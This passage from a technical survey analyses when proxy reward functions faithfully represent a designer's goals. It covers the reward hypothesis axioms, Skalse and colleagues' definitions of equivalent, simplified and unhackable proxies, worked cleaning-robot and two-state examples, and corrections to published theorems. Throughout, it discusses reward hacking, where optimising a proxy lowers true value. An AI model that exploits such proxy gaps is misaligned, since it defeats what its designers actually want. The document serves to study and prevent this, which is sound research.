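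### Preferences over histories

The inequality test applies to one ranking in one environment. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) instead asked what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a Markov reward to represent them in any environment. They start from a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A policy in an environment produces such a lottery, and the researchers rank policies by these lotteries.

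If the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and the ranking follows expected utility. One could then define the reward for a step as the utility it adds. But that reward might depend on the whole history so far, and a Markov reward may not. To close the gap, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery in which step t comes first and lottery A follows. For each step t, there must be a factor γ between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, these two mixtures tie:

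1/(1 + γ) (t·A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ~ 1/(1 + γ) (t·B) + γ/(1 + γ) A

Taking expected utilities of both sides and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting a step t in front of two lotteries A and B shrinks the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t) that depends only on the step. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step alone. Then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Applying this repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is the usual discounted sum if γ is constant.

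Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and that the reward is then unique up to a positive factor. This determines the reward far more tightly than on the circle, where every direction within an arc gives the same ordering. The reward is more tightly determined here because the person has ranked every lottery over histories, including histories that a given environment never produces.

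The task of taking a different action in each of two states breaks the fifth axiom. The designer wants action 1 in the second state if the first action was 0, and action 0 if it was 1. Since γ(t) is never negative, an earlier step can shrink or cancel a later preference but cannot reverse it. If the state records the earlier action, an ordinary reward can express the task. A proxy can therefore accurately represent a goal that depends on the past, as long as its states include the relevant history. Adding history to the state makes the problem larger, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

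### Goals that break the other axioms

Continuity fails when one aim has absolute priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Suppose p and q are safe lotteries and p is better. A mixture of p and the bad outcome is worse than q if the bad outcome has any positive probability, and better than q if that probability is zero, so no probability produces a tie. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have utilities, but these may be lists of numbers compared lexicographically. The 2025 paper extends his theorem to sequences of steps, with a list of rewards for each step.

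How much this matters depends on the policy set. Consider three delivery policies for a robot:

| Policy | Probability of an accident | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0 |
| Brisk | 0 | 10 |
| Reckless | 0.001 | 50 |

Ranking by safety first and speed second puts the brisk policy first, the slow policy second and the reckless policy last. A single reward can reproduce this ranking by subtracting 60,000 points per accident, which gives scores of 10, 0 and −10. The same method works for any finite list of policies if the penalty is large enough. But suppose the set also includes a mixture that is brisk with probability 0.9 and reckless with probability 0.1. Its accident probability is 0.0001 and its speed score is 14, so its total is 8. The reward ranks it above the slow policy, even though the slow policy has no accidents. A larger penalty doesn't remove this error, because a mixture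 with a small enough probability of recklessness still scores above the slow policy.

A reward that counts only accidents can still capture the designer's first priority. It never strictly reverses the designer's ranking, even with mixtures of policies, but it leaves the slow and brisk policies tied. Reproducing the full ranking takes two rewards, with the second used only to break ties in the first. Few designers may want so strict a priority, however, because it ranks the slowest robot above the fastest even if this prevents only one accident in a billion trips.

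A limit on accidents is a more common way to protect safety, and it violates independence. Suppose the goal is the highest speed at which the accident probability is no more than 0.0005, and any policy over the limit ranks below all those within it. The brisk policy then beats the reckless one. Mixing each of them evenly with the slow policy reverses the order, because the brisk mixture scores 5 for speed, while the reckless mixture scores 25 and just meets the limit. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form. The charge of 60,000 still gives the correct ranking of the original three policies. Once the even mixture of slow and reckless is added, no reward function can give the correct ranking, because the goal puts the mixture first and a reward function must place it between slow and reckless, which both rank below brisk. A proxy for such a goal has to predict speed and accidents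 separately and apply the limit directly, rather than replace it with a charge.

Completeness fails when someone has no view at all on a pair, which is different from being indifferent. Suppose a designer in the two-state example judges that π11 is better than π01 and that π00 is better than π10, and declines to compare any others. The identity among the four values can also take this form:

J(π01) − J(π10) = 2 [J(π00) − J(π10)] + 2 [J(π11) − J(π01)]

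Both brackets are positive, so π01 beats π10 by more than twice the margin by which π00 beats π10. This means π01 also beats π00, a comparison the designer had not specified. Only one of the 12 arcs, the one that contains the true reward, fits the designer's two judgments, so any reward that fits them orders all six pairs of policies as the true reward does.

When a designer leaves some pairs of policies unranked, a proxy can still be faithful to the comparisons the designer made. The linear test still applies, without inequalities for the unranked pairs. If several orderings fit, one can keep all the matching rewards and call one policy better than another only when they all agree. For example, judging only that π11 beats π01 leaves six arcs, which disagree about every remaining pair. The 17 ways of stating objectives that Subramani and colleagues compared all produce complete and transitive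 orderings, so none of them can leave a pair unranked.

Bowling and colleagues defend transitivity briefly, on the ground that no coherent goal involves a cycle. They also point out that irrational behaviour does not show that a person's goals are irrational. Both replies concern one person, whereas designers often pool the judgments of many. Suppose three annotators rank three policies as follows:

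| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | π11 | π01 | π00 |
| Second | π01 | π00 | π11 |
| Third | π00 | π11 | π01 |

For each annotator, there is a reward function that represents that annotator's ranking of the three policies. But two of the three annotators prefer π11 to π01, two prefer π01 to π00, and two prefer π00 to π11. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no reward function can represent them, and any strict ranking of the three policies contradicts at least one of them.

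A proxy could instead preserve the ranking given by the average of the annotators' rewards, which is always transitive. But the annotators' rankings do not determine that average. If each annotator's best, middle and worst policies score 2, 1 and 0, all three policies tie with a total of 3. Doubling the first annotator's scores does not change that person's ranking, but the totals become 5, 4 and 3, and the pooled ranking now matches the first annotator's. Averaging therefore requires a decision about how much weight to give each person's preferences, and comparisons between policies contain no information about that.

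## Three degrees of agreement between a proxy and the true ordering

A proxy reward can disagree with the true reward about two policies in three ways. It can tie them when one is better under the true reward, separate them when the true reward ties them, or rank them in the opposite order, which is a strict reversal. Strict reversals are the most worrying because training on the proxy can then make a good policy worse. The doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) gives the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which may learn to capture them in ways that make it likely to lose the game.

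Skalse and colleagues define three degrees of agreement between two rewards, relative to a set of policies. The rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies identically, including ties. A proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it keeps every tie, adds at least one, and reverses no strict preference. Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank two policies in strictly opposite orders, though one may tie policies that the other ranks apart. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value.

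Let J be a policy's value under the true reward and Ĵ its value under the proxy. We can plot each policy as a point, with J on the horizontal axis and Ĵ on the vertical axis.

| Relation | Condition on every pair π, π′ | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | J(π) > J(π′) exactly when Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′) | a strictly increasing curve |
| Simplification | J(π) > J(π′) implies Ĵ(π) ≥ Ĵ(π′), and J(π) = J(π′) implies Ĵ(π) = Ĵ(π′), with at least one new tie | an increasing curve with flat parts |
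| Unhackable | never J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) | no two points on a downward slope |

The plot of an unhackable pair can have vertical steps as well as flat ones, because the proxy may assign different values to policies whose true values are equal. The conditions depend only on the values of J and Ĵ, so they also apply when J and Ĵ come from two dynamics models, as in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*.

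### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. It chooses deterministically, so it has eight policies, one for each set of rooms it could clean. A reward is a list of three numbers, one per room in that order, and a policy's value is the sum for the rooms it cleans.

| Rooms cleaned | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] |
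|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Suppose the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [1, 1, 1], and the designer leaves out the kitchen, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This proxy reverses none of the 28 pairs of policies, but it is not a simplification because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen, which has the same true value. If the designer also leaves out the bedroom, the proxy [1, 0, 0] reverses one pair. It ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, although their true values are 1 and 2.

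A designer might instead include every room but ignore the differences between them. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1], which counts rooms. Any single room is truly worth at most 2 and any two rooms at least 2.5, so counting rooms never reverses the true order. The eight possible sets of rooms all have different true values, so there are no true ties for the proxy to break, and it is a simplification. If the kitchen were truly worth 3 instead of 2, it would be worth more than the attic and bedroom together (2.5), but the proxy would still rank those two rooms higher.

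If the true rewards for the attic and bedroom stay fixed, the room count is a simplification as long as the kitchen's true reward is more than 0.5 and less than 2.5. At exactly 2.5, the kitchen ties with the attic and bedroom together. The proxy breaks that tie, so it is no longer a simplification, although the proxy and true reward are still unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rough guide that the details a proxy omits should together matter less than any single detail it keeps. They found no simple rule that covers every case, so a designer has to compare the sets of rooms directly.

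Adding one tie can also force others. If a proxy ties cleaning the bedroom and kitchen with cleaning all three rooms, its reward for the attic must be 0, so the other three pairs of policies that differ only in the attic also tie. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, and setting the attic's reward to 0 flattens the cube into a square.

### Symmetric but not transitive

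Unhackability is symmetric, because swapping the proxy and the true reward leaves any reversal in place. Simplification is not symmetric. For example, counting rooms simplifies the reward values [1, 1.5, 2], but those values do not simplify counting rooms.

Unhackability is not transitive. A constant reward gives every policy the same value, so it never reverses another reward's ranking of two policies and is unhackable with respect to every reward. If unhackability were transitive, any two rewards would therefore be unhackable with respect to each other. But R and −R rank every pair of policies in opposite orders, except the pairs that R ties.

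Transitivity can also fail when none of the rewards is constant. For the cleaning robot, there is no reversal between [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0], or between [1, 1, 0] and [1, 0, 0], but there is one between [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0]. A designer who compares each revision of a reward only with the previous version could therefore introduce a reversal relative to the original without noticing. A chain of simplifications doesn't have this problem, since each simplification keeps all existing ties and reverses nothing.

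### Changes that preserve the whole ranking

Multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves the ranking of policies in any policy set. So does adding a constant c to every reward, provided that runs never end, because this raises every policy's value by c/(1 − γ). If a policy could end a run early, a positive c would favour policies that keep the run going.

Potential-based shaping is a more general change, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

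R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra reward over a run is [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …, and each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so every run loses Φ(s₀), which depends only on where it starts. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this argument does not depend on the dynamics. Ng and colleagues proved the result for optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) credits them with observing that it extends easily to all policies.

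In the two-state example, adding 1, 2, −1 and 0 to the four rewards is shaping with potentials of −2 for state 0 and 0 for state 1. Adding a constant c to every reward is also shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) for every state.

The last harmless change redistributes reward over next states. Suppose an action leads to one state with probability 0.25 and to another with probability 0.75. Raising the reward for the first outcome by 3 and lowering it for the second by 1 leaves the expected reward unchanged, so no policy's value changes. Unlike shaping, redistribution depends on the dynamics. If the two outcomes became equally likely, the same change would add 1 to the action's expected reward and might alter the ranking.

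Skalse proves that two rewards rank all stationary policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, shaping and redistribution. He also counts the dimensions. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward that depends on the next state consists of |S|²|A| numbers. Redistribution accounts for |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions, because for each state and action, all but one of the |S| rewards can change freely and the last must keep the average fixed. Shaping accounts for |S| more, one for each potential. That leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which is also the dimension of the region of visit counts. Scaling accounts for one of them.

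With ten states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. Redistribution takes up 360 dimensions, shaping 10 and scaling 1, so 371 dimensions have no effect on the ranking. The other 29 determine the ranking of all stationary policies, so a proxy that is equivalent on all stationary policies has to match the true reward in all 29 dimensions. On a smaller set of policies, other changes can also leave the ranking the same. For the four deterministic policies of the two-state example, all rewards on the same arc of the circle give the same ranking.

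### Agreement on the best policy alone

Far more rewards agree with the true reward on the best policy than on the whole ranking of policies. Skalse describes all the rewards that agree on the best policy as those R′ for which each state s can be given a number ψ(s) that meets two conditions. The expected value of R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) must equal ψ(s) for every truly best action a, and it must be smaller than ψ(s), by any amount, for every other action.

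In the two-state example with the true reward (1, 0, 0, 3), action 1 is best in both states. Setting ψ to 0 gives rewards of the form (−x, 0, −y, 0), where x and y are any positive numbers. The policy π11 has value 0 and is always best. π01 has value −x, π10 has value −y, and π00 has value −1.5x − 0.5y.

| Penalties | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| y > 3x | π11, π01, π00, π10 |
| x < y < 3x | π11, π01, π10, π00 |
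| y < x | π11, π10, π01, π00 |

Only the first row matches the true ordering. When each state has a single best action, a small enough error in the reward, in any direction, leaves the best policy unchanged. But a small error in one of the 29 dimensions that matter for the ranking always changes the ranking of some stationary policies.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives a method for rewriting a reward so that the same policies remain optimal when the discount factor changes. The method does not always preserve the ranking of the other policies, and the paper leaves open whether any similar method could.

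The distinction also affects what inverse reinforcement learning can recover. If people always acted optimally, their behaviour would show which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. If they choose better actions more often, according to a known formula, we can infer how much worse the others are from how often people choose them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that methods based on the standard formulas learn a reward that orders all policies correctly, if the formula correctly describes the people observed.

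### The objection that the standard is too strict

Unhackability is a weaker condition than equivalence, but a single reversed pair violates it. Skalse and colleagues show why this may be too strict with the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. The proxy would rank a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty below any policy that washes a few plates, while the true reward would rank it far above. This reversal hardly matters, because an agent is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

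Skalse and colleagues reply that good policies with low proxy scores can still be a problem if they are simple, because training may reach such a policy early. The designers would then see good behaviour and come to trust the proxy, but the true reward would fall as training continued. Counting only the changes that raise the proxy does not help either, because every reversal includes such a change, from the policy with the lower proxy value to the one with the higher. They suggest that future work should weight reversals by how likely training is to encounter them, which would require assumptions about the path training takes.

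*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes the definition as particularly strict, but applies it to only two policies, the best policy under the proxy and a reference policy. If the proxy ranks its best policy strictly above the reference, unhackability requires only that this policy be at least as good as the reference under the true reward. This condition is much easier to meet, but it guarantees nothing about a training run that stops before reaching the proxy's best policy.

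Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the standard as "clearly too restrictive" because, they argue, only a rescaled copy of the true reward can meet it. This overstates the case, because shaped and redistributed rewards can also meet it, as can other proxies when the policy set is small, like the cleaning robot's. Their alternative is based on how designers choose proxies. Someone who wants shorter commutes might reward average speed, because the two go together in ordinary traffic. They therefore require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy.

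The two standards can disagree about the cleaning robot. Suppose the base policy tosses a fair coin for each room. The proxy [1, 1, 1] then has a correlation of 0.91 with the true reward [1, 1.5, 3], while the proxy [1, 1, 0] has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward [1, 1, 1]. The first proxy has the higher correlation, but it is the one with a reversal. A robot that fully optimises it still cleans all three rooms, which is also best under the true reward, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not count the result as reward hacking. The reversal matters only if training stops early, for instance when the robot cleans the attic and bedroom but cleaning the kitchen alone would have been better.

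A reversal also doesn't show how bad the resulting policy is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that knowing two rewards are hackable doesn't show whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. Under the proxy [1, 0, 0], the robot may clean one room when it could have cleaned two, but the house is still cleaner than it would be without the robot. The paper proposes comparing a policy's value with the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. To judge whether a shortfall is catastrophic, it adds a second, usually much lower reference point, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

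The standard is too weak in one respect, because it doesn't limit how much true value can be lost between policies that the proxy ties. With the proxy [1, 1, 0], a robot that cleans all three rooms can stop cleaning the kitchen without lowering its proxy reward. With a constant proxy reward, it can stop cleaning altogether, and the true value falls from 3 to 0 without any reversal. Skalse considers such losses much less concerning, because they come from random drift and the proxy does not encourage them.

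## Proxy rewards on finite policy sets

When the policies being compared form a finite list, ruling out strict reversals comes down to a finite list of linear inequalities. Let R be the true reward and R̂ the proxy. For every pair of policies in which the true ordering strictly prefers π to π′, the proxy must satisfy

⟨R̂, F(π) − F(π′)⟩ ≥ 0

The sign is ≥ and not > because an unhackable proxy may add ties. Pairs that the true reward ties add no inequality.

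### The cone of unhackable proxies

The proxies that satisfy all these inequalities form a cone, which means adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another. The cone contains the true reward and every trivial reward.

Averaging two unhackable proxies is therefore safe, even if they disagree with each other. For the cleaning robot with true reward [1, 1, 1], one designer might leave out the kitchen and another the attic, giving the proxies [1, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1]. These rank the attic and the kitchen in opposite orders, but neither reverses the true ordering, and neither does their average, [0.5, 1, 0.5].

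The true reward [1, 1, 1] strictly ranks 22 of the robot's 28 pairs of policies, so an unhackable proxy must satisfy 22 inequalities. These reduce to the condition that no room's proxy reward is greater than the sum of the other two. The unhackable proxies are therefore the triples of numbers that could be the side lengths of a triangle, including a flat one. The proxy [1, 1, 0] meets the condition because 1 equals 1 + 0, while [1, 0, 0] fails because 1 is greater than 0 + 0.

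The cone is also easy to describe in the two-state example. Let the true reward now be (0, 3, 1, 1), in the same column order as before, which gives the ordering π00 < π01 < π11 < π10. Let the proxy be (0, 3, c, 1), where c may differ from the true reward for action 0 in state 1. If the designer forgot that reward, c = 0.

| c | π00 | π01 | π11 | π10 | Compared with the true ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
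| −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | top pair reversed |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | top pair tied |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | identical (true reward) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | bottom pair tied |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | bottom pair reversed |

The proxy is unhackable when c is between 0 and 2. These are the only non-trivial unhackable proxies for this ordering, apart from scaling and changes that raise every policy's value equally.

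Adding a policy keeps the existing inequalities and may add others, so the cone can shrink but never grow. If the list contained only π00, π11 and π10, any c from 0 to 6 would pass. Adding π01, which belongs between π00 and π11, lowers the upper limit to 2. Adding the policy that picks each action half the time then leaves the range unchanged, because its proxy value of 2 + c/2 stays between the values of π01 and π11 for every c from 0 to 2.

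### Checking a given proxy

One can check a proxy for reversals by sorting the policies by true value and grouping those that tie. The proxy has no reversals exactly when the highest proxy value in each group is no greater than the lowest in the group above. If no policies tie in true value, only neighbours in the ranking need to be compared, so a list of 200 policies takes 199 comparisons instead of the 19,900 needed to compare every pair.

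The proxy values are usually easy to estimate by running each policy and averaging the discounted proxy reward it earns. The true ordering has to come from another source, such as careful human evaluation, and anyone who could easily get it for every policy would not need a proxy. The check is therefore most useful on a sample of policies that someone has evaluated thoroughly.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use inequalities of the same kind to build a short test for robots. The test checks only whether every policy that is best under the robot's reward is also best under the person's, which is a weaker requirement than a correct ranking. They assume that the robot acts optimally for its own reward and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. They then remove redundant inequalities using linear programming, a standard method for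 problems with linear constraints.

A test may need only a few questions. In a small grid world with an island surrounded by water, two questions about which of two routes is better are enough to test any such robot. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues collected 100 preferences from a simulated person, and one test with perfect accuracy used six of them. A pilot using real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

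A constant reward also passes the check but is useless. Brown and colleagues rule it out by requiring strict inequalities, and Abel and colleagues do so with the margin in their algorithm.

### Turning a reward until two policies tie

With one exception, described below, every finite set of policies allows a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually changing the true reward R into −R.

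Each difference in value between two policies that is positive under R is negative under −R. Values change continuously with the reward, so each of these differences passes through zero as the reward moves from R to −R. A finite list of policies has only finitely many differences, so there is a first moment when one or more of them reach zero. The reward at that moment reverses none of R's strict preferences, but it ties at least one pair of policies that R separates. It is therefore unhackable with respect to R but not equivalent to it.

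However, this reward might still be trivial. The straight line from R to −R passes through the zero reward, where every pair becomes tied at once, so the path has to go around the trivial rewards.

To build such a path, first remove any part of R that affects all the policies equally. This leaves a reward R₀ that is a combination of the differences between the policies' visit counts. Then choose a second combination of those differences, U, that is perpendicular to R₀ and has the same length, and follow

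R(θ) = R₀ cos θ + U sin θ

as θ goes from 0 to 180 degrees. The length of R(θ) never changes, so it is never zero. It is also never trivial, because a trivial reward is perpendicular to every difference between visit counts, and a non-zero combination of those differences cannot be perpendicular to all of them.

If R itself is trivial, it has no strict preferences to reverse and any non-trivial proxy will do.

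In the two-state example, raising c turns the reward one way, with the first tie at c = 2, and lowering c turns it the other way, with the first tie at c = 0.

The proof needs a finite list of policies because it uses the first tie reached when rotating the reward. With infinitely many policies, ties may occur at smaller and smaller angles, so there may be no first one. The proof also requires that the reward can be rotated freely. Dynamics models have no equivalent of this rotation, and they lack a similar guarantee even on finite lists.

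If the true ordering has no ties, the proxies that the theorem adds are all on the boundary of the cone. Inside the boundary, every inequality is strict and the proxy ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. A reward learned from data will almost never tie two policies, so if it passes the check on a list with no true ties, it almost certainly has the true ordering. The theorem matters more for deliberately simplified rewards.

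When the true reward has ties, proxies inside the cone can also differ from the true ordering. For the cleaning robot with true reward [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 1.2, 0.9] strictly satisfies all the inequalities but ranks the bedroom above the attic, even though the two have equal true value.

### When all the visit counts lie on one line

Skalse and colleagues state their theorem for any finite list of policies with at least two different sets of visit counts. In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected this condition by adding that the visit counts must not all lie on one line.

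The simplest case is a set of two policies. If one is truly better, a proxy that ranks them correctly is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses them is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial, because there are no other policies for it to separate. The kind of proxy that the theorem guarantees therefore cannot exist in this case.

More policies on the same line do not help. Each policy's visit counts can then be written as F(π₀) + k[F(π₁) − F(π₀)], where k is the policy's position on the line, so its proxy value is

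Ĵ(π) = Ĵ(π₀) + k⟨R̂, F(π₁) − F(π₀)⟩

The inner product is the same for every policy. If it is positive, the proxy ranks the policies by their position on the line. If it is negative, the proxy reverses that order, and if it is zero, all the policies tie. In the two-state example, the visit counts of π00, π11 and the policy that stays in its current state with probability 0.75 lie on a line, because the third policy's counts are halfway between those of the other two.

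The proof fails on a line because there is no perpendicular direction U, and every path from R to −R passes through a trivial reward. Skalse and colleagues overlooked this because they counted linearly independent visit counts (none is a weighted sum of the others), and two different policies have two of these. But a trivial reward gives all policies the same value, which need not be zero, so one should count the differences between visit counts, and two policies have only one difference.

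*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the correction minor, which is true for long lists. If the list contains every deterministic policy and all states are reachable, the visit counts lie on one line only when there is a single state with two actions. But people often compare just two policies, for instance when a company decides whether to replace an old system with a new one. A proxy can then only rank the two correctly, rank them in the wrong order, or fail to distinguish them.

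### Which rewards have a simplification

The proxy found by turning the reward may not be a simplification, because turning can break a tie under the true reward before it creates a new one, as it would for the cleaning robot with [1, 1, 1]. Another theorem by Skalse and colleagues establishes when a non-trivial reward can keep all the existing ties and add a new one.

The condition compares two dimensions. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the visit counts on the list differ, which is 1 if they lie on a line and 2 if they lie in a plane. This is called the affine dimension of the visit counts. Let K be the number of independent directions in which truly tied policies differ from each other. To find K, one groups the tied policies, subtracts one policy's visit counts from those of the others in its group, and counts the independent differences across all the groups. A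 non-trivial simplification exists if and only if

K ≤ D − 2

To see why, ignore changes to the reward that shift all values equally. Rewards then have D dimensions, and a proxy keeps the true ties only if it assigns zero value to the K directions between tied policies. This leaves D − K dimensions. If only one is left, every proxy that keeps the ties is a multiple of the true reward. A positive multiple gives the same ranking, a negative one reverses it, and zero is trivial. If at least two are left, we can rotate the true reward towards its opposite without breaking any ties, and the reward at which the first new tie appears is a simplification.

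The cleaning robot's policies differ in three directions, one for each room, so D = 3. The true reward [1, 1.5, 2] has no ties, so K = 0 and a simplification exists, such as the room count [1, 1, 1]. The room count ties all the policies that clean a single room, which differ by exchanging the attic for the bedroom or the bedroom for the kitchen. Policies that clean two rooms are also tied and differ by the same exchanges, so K = 2, which exceeds D − 2 = 1. The room count therefore has no non-trivial simplification, and any proxy that keeps its ties must reward all three rooms equally.

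Ties in different groups can overlap in larger environments too. Skalse and colleagues describe an obstacle that an agent can pass in several ways without affecting its reward. Policies that behave differently after the obstacle may all have the same choice of detours, and those detours count only once towards K.

The published theorem also needs a correction, because it uses the number of linearly independent visit counts on the list instead of D. That number is D + 1, since every policy's visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the line, plane or larger flat space that contains them does not pass through the origin. For two policies of different value, K is 0 and there are two linearly independent visit counts, so the published condition holds, but the only simplification of the ranking ties the two policies, which is trivial. The published condition holds for every non-trivial reward, since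 K is then less than D. The proof is sound if one reads the dimension as D.

The same slip affects a corollary, which states that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever a list has at least two policies and all their values are different. For such a list, one exists exactly when the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, so the corollary is always false for two policies.

### Simplifications in the two-state example

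The visit counts of the four deterministic policies lie in a plane, so D = 2. An ordering without ties has K = 0, which just meets the condition. For the ordering π00 < π01 < π11 < π10, the simplifications occur at the two ends of the range of c in the table above. The reward (0, 3, 2, 1) ties the two lowest policies, π00 and π01, and (0, 3, 0, 1) ties the two highest, π11 and π10.

No simplification ties the middle pair, π01 and π11. All rewards in this environment satisfy J(π00) + J(π11) = 1.5 J(π01) + 0.5 J(π10). If π01 and π11 both have the value v, this becomes

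J(π00) = [v + J(π10)] / 2

so the value of π00 must be halfway between v and the value of π10. But π00 should be worth no more than v, and π10 no less. Both can be true only if all four policies have the same value.

Neither simplification can be simplified further. Each has one tied pair, so K = 1, which is more than D − 2 = 0. Skalse and colleagues got the same result by computer, finding that any reward that ties three of the policies also ties the fourth. Their published condition would wrongly allow another simplification, because there are three linearly independent visit counts.

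Each of the 12 orderings that rewards can represent has two non-trivial simplifications, but the pair that neither can tie is not always the middle one. For π01 < π00 < π11 < π10, one simplification ties the bottom pair and the other ties the middle pair, but none can tie the top pair. Which distinctions a proxy can safely ignore therefore depends on the visit counts, and a designer cannot tell from the ranking alone.

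### Policies outside the list

If no policies in a finite list tie under the true reward, a slightly inaccurate proxy can still rank them correctly. For example, when the true reward is (0, 3, 1, 1), a proxy can get all four rewards wrong and still preserve the ranking of the deterministic policies, as long as every error is less than 0.25. The tightest constraint comes from π00 and π01, whose values differ by 0.5. Errors of size e can change that difference by at most 2e.

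If the list contains all the deterministic policies, an unhackable proxy also gives some protection when training runs to completion. Every stationary policy's visit counts are a weighted average of the deterministic policies' counts, so no stationary policy has a higher proxy value than the best deterministic one. At least one policy that is best under the true reward is therefore also best under the proxy. But the proxy may tie it with worse policies, so at c = 0 training could settle on π11, with a true value of 3, instead of π10, with a true value of 4.

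The ranking guarantee itself covers only the policies on the list, and training usually adjusts action probabilities gradually, which produces other policies. Consider a policy that chooses at random in state 0 and always takes action 0 in state 1. Its visit counts are (0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0). The proxy with c = 2 reverses none of the six pairs of deterministic policies, but it ranks this new policy above π11, which is truly better:

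| Policy | True value (c = 1) | Proxy value (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| π11 | 3 | 3 |
| New policy | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| π10 | 4 | 5 |

If training goes from π11 to the new policy and then to π10, the loss in true value is temporary. If it stops at the new policy, the proxy has improved by 0.4 and the true value has fallen by the same amount. Adding the new policy to the list would have lowered the upper limit on c from 2 to 1.5, which would have ruled out this proxy.

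In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) proves that enlarging the set of policies can increase, but never reduce, the largest amount by which a proxy overestimates any policy's value. Wahi also notes that a search through a larger set may not find the policy with the largest overestimate. A ranking reversal outside the list is therefore a risk, and whether it causes harm depends on which policies training reaches.

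Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation standard has the same limitation, because it concerns only behaviour under the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes their remedy, which penalises the trained policy for moving its visit counts away from the base policy's. The penalty is heavier when the correlation is weaker, and for the same spread of proxy rewards it is about twice as strong at 0.5 as at 0.9.

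Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train policies in a controlled setting and validating the results before deployment. A company that has checked a proxy on twelve finished policies can use it to choose among them. If the company then trains the chosen policy further on the same proxy, the result is a thirteenth policy, and the earlier check does not show whether it is better or worse than the original.

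## Proxy rewards when policies can be mixed or varied continuously

Suppose three options have true values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a proxy gives them 0.3, 0.35 and 0.6. The proxy ranks all three correctly. Now add a mixture that follows the best option with probability 1/3 and the worst with probability 2/3. Its true value is 0.4, which is below the middle option's 0.5. Its proxy value is also 0.4, which is above the middle option's 0.35. The proxy therefore strictly reverses the true order of the mixture and the middle option.

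A mixture that puts weight w on the best option and the rest on the worst has a true value of 0.2 + 0.6w and a proxy value of 0.3 + 0.3w. Its true value is lower than the middle option's when w is less than 1/2, and its proxy value is higher than the middle option's when w is more than 1/6, so every weight between 1/6 and 1/2 gives a reversal.

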